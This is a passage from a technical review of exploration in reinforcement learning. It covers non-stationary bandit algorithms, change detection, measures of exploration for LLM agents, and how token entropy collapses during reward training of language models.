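Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that situation, and κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until a neglected action is worth testing. Planning also spreads the bonus backwards through the maze, so the agent can travel many steps to test a distant action.

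In the two-action example, suppose the agent adds this bonus directly to the stored values when it chooses, with κ = 0.01. While the rewards stay the same, it tries B about once every 2,500 steps. If B's reward changes to 2, the first try raises B's stored value to 0.65, and the next waits shorten to about 1,200, 460 and 90 steps. The agent switches to B within about 4,300 steps of the change. If it instead tried B at random, still about once every 2,500 steps, switching would take about 10,000 steps.

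But Dyna-Q+ keeps testing actions even when the world is stable. Sutton notes that it earned slightly less reward than it could have during the first 3,000 steps, and would eventually fall behind plain Dyna-Q in a maze that never changed. He suggests using a second learning process to adjust κ to how much the environment varies. The agent can keep a separate timer for every action in every position because these mazes have only a few dozen positions. Such timers are impossible when situations rarely repeat exactly.

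### Averages that never forget

With the constant step size used so far, old results gradually lose weight. Many bandit algorithms instead average all the rewards an action has earned. After 1,000 tries of A that each earned a reward of 1, it takes 1,000 failures to bring the average down to 0.5, compared with seven failures when the step size is constant.

In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) show that more random exploration doesn't fix this. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action at that moment. In their example, one action always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 for the first half of the run and 1 after that. The second action's average passes 0.5 only when its new successes outnumber its old failures.

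Raising ε produces more successes after the change, but also more failures before it. The agent makes about the same number of random tries in each half, so there is at least a 50 percent chance that the run ends before the average passes 0.5. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for any value of ε, there is an environment with at most one change in which the agent loses at least T/8 over T rounds, or at least 1,250 in a run of 10,000 rounds.

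Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms explore more selectively. They give each action a score, its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and take the action with the highest score. A common form is

score(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln T / n(a))

where n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The bonus is large for actions with few tries.

Mendelson and Tadmor show how UCB can also get stuck. Suppose actions A and B both give a reward of 0 for the first 1,200 of 10,000 rounds, so the agent tries each 600 times. Then A starts to give 1 and B starts to give 0.18. The two scores are tied, and if the agent tries B first, it never tries A again. B's average rises by more than its bonus shrinks, so its score stays above A's, which doesn't change. The agent misses out on 0.82 of reward in each of the remaining 8,800 rounds, or about 7,200 in total. In a popular variant, the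 bonus of neglected actions grows slowly with time, but Mendelson and Tadmor prove the same worst-case bound for it.

With lifetime averages, the asymmetry between good and bad news can reverse. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, ran a simulation with three actions that succeeded with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. At round 3,000 the third action improved to 0.9, and at round 5,000 it fell back to 0.4. UCB reacted very fast to the improvement because it had rarely tried the third action, so that action's uncertainty bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first action. If UCB took the third action in all 2,000 good rounds, it would need about 8,000 bad ones to bring that action's average down to the first action's 0.5. The uncertainty bonus shortens that wait somewhat, but the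 run had only 5,000 rounds left.

Garivier and Moulines also prove that the lower an agent's regret is in a stable environment, the higher its guaranteed minimum regret is in some environment that changes. If its regret over T rounds in a stable environment is R, then its regret in some environment with two changes is at least a constant times T/R. Suppose an agent tries a poor action only 100 times in a million rounds. The gaps between tries average 10,000 rounds, so the action could become the best one for several thousand rounds and get worse again before the agent next tries it.

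An algorithm that does very well in stable environments, with regret that grows like log T over T rounds, can have regret of order T/log T when rewards change. Ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 for a million rounds. The best possible guarantee across both cases is of order √T, or 1,000.

### Forgetting on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to discount or discard old results whether or not anything has changed. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ each round. Garivier and Moulines set γ to 0.9975 in their simulation, which leaves a result from 1,000 rounds ago with about 8 percent of its original weight. Sliding-window UCB uses only results from the last τ rounds.

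Forgetting old results helps an agent notice both when an action gets worse and when a neglected one gets better. If an action starts failing, forgetting its old successes makes its average fall sooner. Forgetting a neglected action's results makes its uncertainty bonus grow. In discounted UCB, the bonus becomes about 3.5 times as large after 1,000 rounds without a try. In sliding-window UCB, an action with no tries left in the window gets an infinite score, so the agent has to test it again.

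In the three-action simulation, both methods lost much less time after the changes than ordinary UCB did. They also tracked an action whose success rate rose and fell smoothly, while ordinary UCB failed to identify the better action. For abrupt changes, Garivier and Moulines prove that regret grows at most like √(CT) log T for discounted UCB and √(CT log T) for the sliding window, where C is the number of changes. These guarantees require designers to know T and C in advance and set the forgetting rate accordingly.

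The window creates a cost of its own, because the agent keeps relearning things that are still true. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window length avoids this in the worst case. With a short window, the agent repeatedly forgets which of two nearly equal actions is better. With a long window, results from before a change can hold it on the wrong action until they expire. For K actions, some environment with at most one change costs it at least

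(1/20) × min(T, (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3))

This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees, because they assume a fixed gap between the actions' rewards, while the new bound lets the gap shrink as the window grows. EXP3.S, an older method that adds random exploration, has regret that grows only like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. But with two actions and the constants in the published bounds, the minimum regret proven for the sliding window exceeds the maximum proven for EXP3.S only in runs of more than a trillion rounds, so the result matters more for theory than for choosing an algorithm.

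Deep learning systems have used the sliding window too. *Agent57* (2020), an agent that plays Atari games, uses a simplified version with some random choices to decide which of its policies, from cautious to exploratory, to run next. It discards old scores because the policies change during training, which makes those scores a poor guide to how well each policy does now.

### Restarting when a detector raises an alarm

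Forgetting on a schedule throws away good information while nothing is happening. A change detector instead lets the agent keep its results until there is evidence that they are out of date. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, run one detector for each action alongside UCB. Their main detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it works as follows:

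1. Average the first M rewards from the action to get a reference level u.
2. After each new reward y, update a running total for falls, g ← max(0, g + u − y − m), where m is a margin that absorbs small fluctuations. A second total tracks rises in the same way.
3. If either total reaches a threshold h, raise an alarm and erase the results for that action, so that UCB starts learning about it afresh.

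Suppose an action used to succeed 90 percent of the time, with a margin of 0.1 and a threshold of 5. While that rate holds, the total for falls tends to shrink by 0.1 per try and stays near zero. If the success rate drops to 30 percent, the total grows by an average of 0.5 per try, so the alarm comes after about ten tries. Seven failures in a row would also set it off, even if they were bad luck. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

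The agent quickly reaches ten tries of its preferred action, but not of the others. Liu and colleagues describe the detectors on neglected actions as short of samples, and they supply more by making the agent choose at random in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is 1 percent and there are two actions, ten tries of the neglected one take 2,000 rounds on average.

The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove for this family of algorithms puts all of these costs into one formula. The expected number of times the agent takes a given action while it is not the best is at most

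(C + F) × (4 ln T / Δ² + π²/3) + C × D + sT/K + π²/3

Here C is the number of changes, F the expected number of false alarms, D the average delay before detection, s the share of forced random choices, K the number of actions and Δ the smallest reward gap between this action and the best one. The first term covers relearning. With T = 100,000 and a gap of 0.5, each change or false alarm adds at most about 187 tries of the worse action. The term sT/K is the number of forced tries that supply the detectors with data, which is 500 if s is 1 percent and there are two actions.

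With well-chosen s and h, regret grows at most like √(CT log(T/C)), but designers again need to know how many changes to expect and the size of the smallest change worth detecting.

In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) remove both requirements by using a likelihood-ratio test. The test splits an action's results at every possible point and measures how much better they fit separate success rates before and after the split than a single rate throughout. After 20 successes and then five failures, the best single rate is 80 percent. The results are about 270,000 times more probable under a rate of 100 percent for the first 20 and zero for the last five. The alarm threshold has to be high because the test checks so many splits that some will appear to show a change by chance.

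They prove that regret grows at most like √(KCT ln T) divided by the square of the smallest change. If all changes are large, this bound is close to the best possible.

Besson and colleagues study two kinds of restart. A local restart erases the results of the action that set off the alarm, while a global restart erases the results of every action. In the earlier example where A fell to 0.6 and B was worth 0.8, a local restart would mostly teach the agent that A is now worth 0.6. A global restart also erases the outdated 0.5 for B, so the agent has to try B again. With many actions, though, a false alarm under global restart wastes many trials, because the agent retests every action it had correctly rejected.

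Restarting search after an alarm doesn't help when a neglected action improves and the preferred one stays the same, because the agent has no new results from the neglected action to set off the alarm. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) notes that a detector can't raise a false alarm before it has enough observations, and for the same reason it can't raise a true one. Besson and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep trying even clearly worse actions, at intervals of order √(KT/C). With two actions (K), two changes (C) and a million rounds (T), that is about once every 1,000 rounds.

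Forced tries are unnecessary if rewards can only fall, because an action the agent rejected can't have become better than its old results suggest. The agent can safely ignore that action until its preferred one gets worse. Forced tries are also unnecessary if every action changes noticeably at the same time, because the agent can then detect the change from its preferred action. Besson and colleagues report that algorithms designed for these two cases can achieve logarithmic regret on some problems. The largest loss of reward from staying adaptable therefore comes from checking whether unused actions have improved.

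### Tying exploration to the size of the error

An agent could also restart exploration without an alarm, by raising ε whenever its predictions are wrong. This method seems direct, but the exploration can end too soon. Suppose ε equals the size of the latest prediction error for A, and A falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The errors are 0.4, 0.36, 0.324 and so on, which add up to 4, so the agent takes about four random actions. Only about two of them go to B, which needs four tries to overtake A. By the time exploration fades, the agent has learned to expect A's lower reward, so the error has disappeared and the agent still prefers A, even though B is better.

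Noise causes the opposite problem. If an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the size of the prediction error stays near 0.5 forever, and so would ε. Such a rule has to distinguish a change in the average reward from ordinary variation, as the change detectors do.

The AdSwitch algorithm, which Besson and colleagues review, retests rejected actions at a rate proportional to the square root of the number of changes it has detected, so an agent explores more in an unstable environment. Each test tries an action several times in a row, with more tries when the algorithm is looking for a smaller change. AdSwitch achieves regret of order √(KCT ln T) without being given the number of changes in advance.

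*Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (Chalmers and Luczak, 2022) changes how much the agent learns from each error but keeps the same exploration rule. It multiplies the prediction error by the probability with which the agent chose the action. An error of −1 on an action with a probability of 0.95 therefore changes its value 19 times as much as an error of +1 on an action with a probability of 0.05. As a result, the agent drops a failing habit quickly but needs repeated evidence to form a new one.

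Chalmers and Luczak tested the new rule against ordinary Q-learning, a standard value-learning method, on a bandit with seven actions. The rewards changed every 100 steps, and the best action became the worst each time. Q-learning was ahead at first, but the new rule overtook it. The test let each method set its own step size, and Q-learning's was usually between 0.7 and 1.5. With a step size that large, Q-learning abandoned the failing action quickly but also settled on a mediocre replacement after one lucky reward.

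With many actions, the new rule did worse than Q-learning because the agent sometimes failed to settle on a new preferred action before the next change. The experiment also favours the rule, since every change makes the preferred action worse. If a rarely used action improved instead, the rule would slow learning, because it shrinks the errors that signal the improvement. Osband's delightful gradient does the opposite, giving rare successes extra weight.

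### Policy churn

Deep value learners also explore by accident, because one update to their neural network can shift the values of many actions in many situations. Schaul and colleagues found that in a typical deep value learner playing Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action, the one with the highest value, in about 10 percent of situations. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5 percent. Over 10 million updates, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times.

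This is called policy churn, and it surprised even specialists. When more than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10 percent of situations, their median answer was 1,000.

To test whether churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained agents on 15 games with ε at either 1 percent or zero after the initial decay, and with either normal or reduced churn. They reduced churn in the agent's behaviour by having it act with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. With ε at zero and normal churn, agents still learned well in many games, so churn alone often provided enough variety. Reducing churn sometimes hurt performance even with ε at 1 percent. With ε at zero and reduced churn, performance collapsed in most games.

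A deep value learner may therefore still be exploring when ε is zero. Churn may produce more useful exploration than isolated random moves, because the agent can follow a changed preference for many steps in a row, as it must to find a shortcut.

However, churn is a limited response to change. It continues whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it supplies alternatives without reacting to errors. It also probably favours actions whose values are already close to the best, since Schaul and colleagues found less churn with a training method that widens the gaps between values. The agent may therefore make few accidental tries of an action that the network rates far below the top one, even if that action is now the best.

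Updates cause churn, so churn stops when the network is frozen. Schaul and colleagues found that agents kept most of the benefit of churn if the network they acted with was refreshed at least about every 1,000 updates, but a frozen network is never refreshed. If ε is also zero, the agent picks the same action every time it gets the same input. It also can't learn from failures, because A's stored value stays at 1.0 however often A fails.

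## How the decay of exploration is measured

The common measures of exploration count different things, so they can disagree about the same agent. Suppose a coding agent saves its work 20 times and can choose among four folders, A to D. For the first ten choices, only A accepts files. Then A becomes read-only and D starts to accept them. B and C never work. The agent chooses as follows:

- Choices 1 to 10: A B A A A A A A A A
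- Choices 11 to 20: A B A B A B A B A B

The agent succeeds nine times out of ten before the change. After it, the agent alternates between two folders that both fail.

### Counting choices

The entropy of the agent's choices rises from 0.47 bits in the first half of the log to 1 bit in the second. By this measure the agent explores more after the change, even though it tries no new actions.

This entropy comes from counting choices, so it can differ from policy entropy. If the agent follows a fixed rule of switching between A and B after each failure, its policy entropy is zero throughout the second half, even though its choices are split evenly.

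A simpler measure is the share of available actions the agent has tried, which is two out of four in both halves. It doesn't show how often the agent tried each one. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use a finer version, the share of choices that went to the least-used action:

MinFrac(t) = min over a of n(a, t) / t

Here n(a, t) is the number of times the agent chose action a in its first t choices. Multiplying the result by the number of actions makes a value of 1 mean perfectly even use. *EVOLvE* (2024) points out that a good agent should have a high value early, when it is trying everything, and a low one later. In the log the value is always zero, because the agent never tries C or D.

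Krishnamurthy and colleagues also measure suffix failures. SuffFail(t) is 1 if the agent never chooses the best action from choice t to the end of the run, and 0 otherwise. The suffix failure rate is the average of SuffFail(t) over many runs. In the log, D is the best folder from choice 11 on and the agent never picks it, so SuffFail(11) is 1.

Counting suffix failures can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in rewards. In one test with five actions and 100 choices, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than the UCB algorithm (0.63 against 0.55 on a rescaled measure). But in half of its ten runs, GPT-4 never chose the best action in the last 50 choices, compared with 2 percent of runs for UCB. In other runs, GPT-4 had settled on the best action early by luck. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the same two measures because its 20 runs are too few to draw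 firm conclusions from rewards.

To count suffix failures, the experimenter has to know which action is best and leave enough choices after t. An agent that picks among five actions at random misses the best one in all of its last three choices 51 percent of the time, but in all of its last 50 only about once in 70,000 runs. A random agent therefore does very well on this measure when many choices remain, so it makes sense to report MinFrac too.

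Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, measure how the agent responds to each result. Loss-shift is the probability that it switches actions after a failure, and win-shift is the probability that it switches after a success. Their rigidity index is

rigidity = 1 − average loss-shift

calculated after a warm-up period. In the second half of the log, the agent switches after every failure, so its rigidity is 0, the lowest possible value, although it never finds the working folder.

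High rigidity isn't always a fault either. If the best action succeeds 75 percent of the time, an agent that knows this should stay with it after a failure. Loss-shift is hard to interpret without win-shift, because an agent that picks between two actions by coin toss will switch half the time, whether it just failed or succeeded. When the temperature was set very high, which makes sampling more random, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51 percent of failures but also after 32 percent of successes. About 2 percent of its answers were invalid, and Wang, Ward and Zhang warn that added randomness may produce formatting errors rather than real exploration.

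| Measure | Choices 1–10 | Choices 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 0% |
| Entropy of choices | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Share of folders tried | 50% | 50% |
| Switches after a failure | 1 of 1 | 9 of 9 |
| Switches after a success | 1 of 9 | no successes |
| Rigidity index | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix failure from the first choice | no | yes |

### Repeated attempts

While these measures follow the choices within a run, pass@k looks at separate attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate is

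pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all failed. For k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary success rate. With a larger k, a correct answer counts even if the model rarely produces it, so researchers use pass@k to measure exploration.

The pass@4 formula is valid only if the attempts are independent and the task stays the same. It gives 93 percent for the whole log, where nine of 20 choices succeeded, but zero for the ten choices after the task changed.

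At large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems the model rarely solves. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time and so has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training reduces its success rate to 0.01 percent, that chance falls to 2.5 percent.

A model can therefore improve at small k but get worse at large k. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a model on leg-counting puzzles before and after reward training. With one attempt, the trained model solved 28 percent and the original 4 percent. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30 percent and the original 40 percent.

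But a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32.

Limits on answer length can distort the comparison too. Yang tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reward training on 1,000 problems. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6 percent of the original model's answers and 12.2 percent of the trained model's, and the trained model stayed ahead at every k tested. At 16,000 tokens, the original model overtook it at large k, but the difference could have been chance. The reversal was statistically supported only at 32,000 tokens. Of nine public models that Yang tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and it was no longer supported after a correction for the number of tests.

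Averages over problems can hide a collapse on a few of them. Yang describes two competition problems that a model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reward training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other, yet its average success rate on the two rose from 11 to 41 percent. In Yang's data, the losses at large k came from the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer.

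*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second limit for agents that use tools, the number of rounds T that the agent may interact with its environment in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to search for the director's name first. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts cannot make up for the missing second search. Raising T therefore tests whether the agent can use what it finds within an attempt, in addition to the variety between attempts that raising k tests.

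Given 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the agent trained with GRPO solved 81 of 100 questions of this kind, and the original agent solved 77. Unlike in the leg-counting test, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, but it was still only four questions at 64 attempts.

### Entropy of tokens and entropy of meanings

Training software for language models usually reports token entropy. This is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in the sampled answers:

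H(token) = average over t of −Σ π(v | text so far) ln π(v | text so far)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Token entropy takes little extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities, but it doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens and is certain of all but one, the final answer, which is 12 or 15 with equal probability. Its average token entropy is only 0.0014. A model that always answers 12 but varies its wording would have a much higher token entropy.

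Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate uncertainty over meanings instead of words. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, apply the idea to reward training. They sample several answers to a problem and group those with the same final result. They then add up the probabilities in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute

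H(meaning) = −Σ P(g) ln P(g)

where P(g) is the probability of group g. The model that splits evenly between 12 and 15 has a semantic entropy of 0.69, and the one that always answers 12 has zero.

Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that reward training raised the token entropy of some models while the entropy of their final answers fell. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that one trained model had an answer entropy of 1.64 on one mathematics benchmark and 4.88 on another, while its token entropy was 0.087 on the first and 0.065 on the second.

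Semantic entropy based on final answers can't detect different routes to the same result. If a model solves a problem sometimes by algebra and sometimes by geometry, its semantic entropy is still zero. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, therefore group correct answers with valid reasoning by solution strategy and compute the effective number of strategies:

N = e^H(Z)

The effective number of strategies a model uses is N = exp(H(Z)), where Z is the strategy and H(Z) is its entropy in nats. Dividing N after training by N before training gives the share of strategies the model has kept. If a model used two strategies equally often before training and now uses one of them 90 percent of the time, N has fallen from 2 to 1.38, so the model has kept 69 percent.

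### Why entropy alone misleads

A model that is always right and uses four strategies equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. So does a model that is always wrong and alternates evenly among four wrong answers. Yu and colleagues separate such cases by splitting the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

H(Y) = H(R) + p × H(Y | correct) + (1 − p) × H(Y | wrong)

The entropy of a model's answers is H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p) H(Y | R = 0), where Y is the complete answer, R is whether it is correct (1 if so, 0 if not), and p is the probability that it is correct. Suppose a model gives the same correct answer half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among eight wrong ones. Its entropy is 1 + 0 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.5 bits. Training that removes all the errors reduces the entropy to zero without removing any correct strategy.

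Yu and colleagues compared six training methods by training the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on the same 8,000 problems. They then tested the trained models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy in the table is for a single answer per problem, and all figures are percentages.

| Training method | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | pass@64, 3B | pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B |
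|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 36.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 77.2 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | collapsed | 93.2 | collapsed | 96.0 | collapsed |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 68.6 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 73.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 71.0 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

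The accuracy rankings did not match the entropy rankings. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still reached 61 and 71 percent accuracy, far above the untrained models. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies.

These two low-entropy models differed much more on pass@64. Clip-Cov scored slightly above the untrained model, while GTPO scored 7 points below it. GTPO also kept the smallest share of strategies. It had lost alternatives that Clip-Cov kept, and neither low entropy nor single-answer accuracy would have revealed this loss.

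The entropy that remains after training may also be of little use. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. When Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. The share of strategies that a model kept was closely related to its pass@64, but this result is based on only six methods at 3B and five at 7B. Yu and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences in the table could be chance.

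The 7B Clip-Cov run's MATH500 score fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Because nearly all responses failed, most updates contained no reward differences to learn from, as happens in a single all-failed group, and Clip-Cov's own correction rarely applied. Yu and colleagues recommend tracking reward variance and response length alongside entropy.

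### Variety within one input and difference across inputs

An agent's reasoning can be varied without having much to do with the problem in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They split the entropy of the reasoning text Z into two parts, where X is the input, meaning everything the agent has read so far:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies within one input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input it came from. Suppose an agent has four lines of reasoning and meets two puzzles equally often. If it picks at random from all four on both puzzles, H(Z) is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If it picks at random from two of them on one puzzle and from the remaining two on the other, H(Z) is still 2 bits, but 1 bit of that is mutual information.

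The mutual information has to be estimated for long texts. *RAGEN-2* samples several reasoning texts for each input in a batch and computes how probable each text would be under every input in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most probable under the input that produced them. With 64 inputs, complete template collapse would give an accuracy of about 1.6 percent, which is chance level.

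In one study, language models were trained on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and mathematics. Retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while the entropy within each input stayed high. Across training runs, one estimate of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The +0.39 correlation is only moderate, so mutual information is more useful as an early warning than as a precise forecast.

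*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to inputs on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The rewards then give the update little direction, while the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from the original model still apply to every input in the same way. To test this, the researchers sorted inputs by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained separate models on each. Both success and mutual information fell from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

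The same idea can test whether an agent responds to an error, by comparing its behaviour on one task with and without the error message. If the probabilities for its next command are the same in both cases, the agent isn't responding to the error, however varied its commands are. But an agent can respond without exploring. If the agent in the log follows its fixed switching rule, each choice in the second half is determined by the one before, so the whole 1 bit of entropy is mutual information between consecutive choices, even though the agent never tries C or D.

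### When an agent has converged

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, give two definitions of convergence for agents with limited memory:

- An agent's behaviour has converged when the number of internal states needed to reproduce all its possible future behaviour can't fall any further.
- Its performance has converged when its performance changes only if its internal state changes.

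They prove that the two can happen at different times.

In a bandit, an agent that has settled on fixed probabilities needs only one state, whether it splits its choices between two actions 99/1 or 50/50, so convergence doesn't imply low entropy. An agent that alternates between actions A and B forever needs two states, one for each next choice.

The definition of converged behaviour covers only situations that can occur in the agent's environment. An agent that always uses folder A, but would switch permanently to D after an error, needs one state if errors can't occur and two if they can. Its record in a stable environment therefore doesn't show whether it would explore after an error.

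### Measuring renewed exploration

To find out whether an agent starts exploring again, researchers need to make a change at a known time, record behaviour before and after it, and compare the results with runs in which nothing changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) uses this design for agents that choose among three groups of tools. All three groups can do the same job, but only one is reliable at a time, and the agent isn't told when the reliable group changes. After 40 shared turns, each run splits into three branches. In the first, a group that used to be reliable becomes reliable again. In the second, a group becomes reliable for the first time. The third is a control in which nothing changes.

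Ye mainly measures the share of the agent's calls that go to the reliable group after each change. Multiplying these shares gives a score for the whole run. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of about 0.24, so one poor response lowers the score sharply. Ye also measures how often an agent calls the same set of groups on every turn after a change, which shows how fixed its routine is.

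Without the control, a result can be mistaken for a strong response to the change. The model mimo-v2.5 gave the first group 82 percent of its calls when that group became reliable again. But it had probably never stopped using that group, because in the control it gave only 40 percent of its calls to the group that was still reliable.

The share of calls can also make an agent look worse than it is. When a group became reliable for the first time, GPT-5.5 made only 25 percent of its calls to that group but still completed 87 percent of its turns, because it called other groups alongside the reliable one.

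It is also useful to measure how long the agent takes to try an alternative and how long its success rate takes to recover. In the log, the agent tries folder B right after its first failure in folder A, but B had failed before. Retrying B once is reasonable, since the old result might be out of date, but the agent then tries it four more times. It doesn't try a new folder or recover within the ten choices, so it helps to record the time to the first untried alternative separately.

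Some agents will, by chance, try an alternative soon after a change. An agent that tries alternatives on 5 percent of its choices has a 40 percent chance of trying at least one in any ten choices, whether or not anything has changed. The results also have to include runs that never recover. If three runs out of ten recover after five choices and the other seven don't recover within 100, the average recovery time for the successful runs is five choices, while the median for all ten is more than 100.

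If an agent is still being trained, the experiment also needs a copy with frozen weights that faces the same change. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the agent recovered because its weights were updated or because of the error messages in its context.

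## How exploration is lost when language models are trained by reward

When a language model is trained by reward, its token entropy usually falls early and fast. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and saw entropy drop from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is right.) A short formula predicts whether an update will lower or raise entropy, and how strongly a new error can push it back up.

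### Likely tokens with high advantages

Suppose an update changes the logits at one position in an answer by small amounts Δz. If π stands for the token probabilities, the entropy at that position changes by roughly

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. If the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connected this to reward. Under the natural gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A, which gives

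ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

For the plain policy gradient, πA replaces A. With either update, entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. One token leads to the right answer and earns 1, and the others earn 0. If the right token is the likeliest one, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Advantages average to zero, so the covariance is simply the average of A × log π:

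0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.357) + 0.2 × (−0.7) × (−1.609) + 0.1 × (−0.7) × (−2.303) ≈ 0.312

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031. Recomputing the probabilities after the update gives a fall of 0.032.

| Probability of the right token | Advantages | Entropy change, natural gradient | Entropy change, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.312η | −0.099η |
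| 0.2 | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | +0.162η | +0.066η |
| 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | +0.150η | +0.032η |

Entropy falls only if the model's most likely token is the right one. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, as expected if a model's likely tokens are mostly good ones.

If the most probable token is wrong, the error raises entropy, but only barely once that token has nearly all the probability. When the probabilities are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 and the second token is now correct, the plain gradient raises entropy by only 0.00002η, about 3,200 times less than in the middle row of the table.

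*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into four kinds, by whether the token is likely or unlikely and whether it is rewarded or penalised. A token counts as likely if its probability is above e^−H, which is 0.45 in the example. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, and the other two kinds of update raise it. Penalties can therefore narrow a policy too. In the top row of the table, the two wrong tokens account for about 70 percent of the fall in entropy under the natural gradient.

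Yu and colleagues checked the covariance formula on successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7 percent. They calculated its predictions from the full set of token probabilities and the logit changes between checkpoints, so the test confirms the approximation but doesn't show that advantages explain those logit changes.

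Hao and colleagues tested the estimate that Cui and colleagues use in training, which takes less compute and treats entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch. Its rank correlation with the true entropy changes at individual tokens was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for Hao and colleagues' own estimate. The formula is therefore reliable at a single position, but the estimate used in training is a poor guide to which tokens are narrowing the policy.

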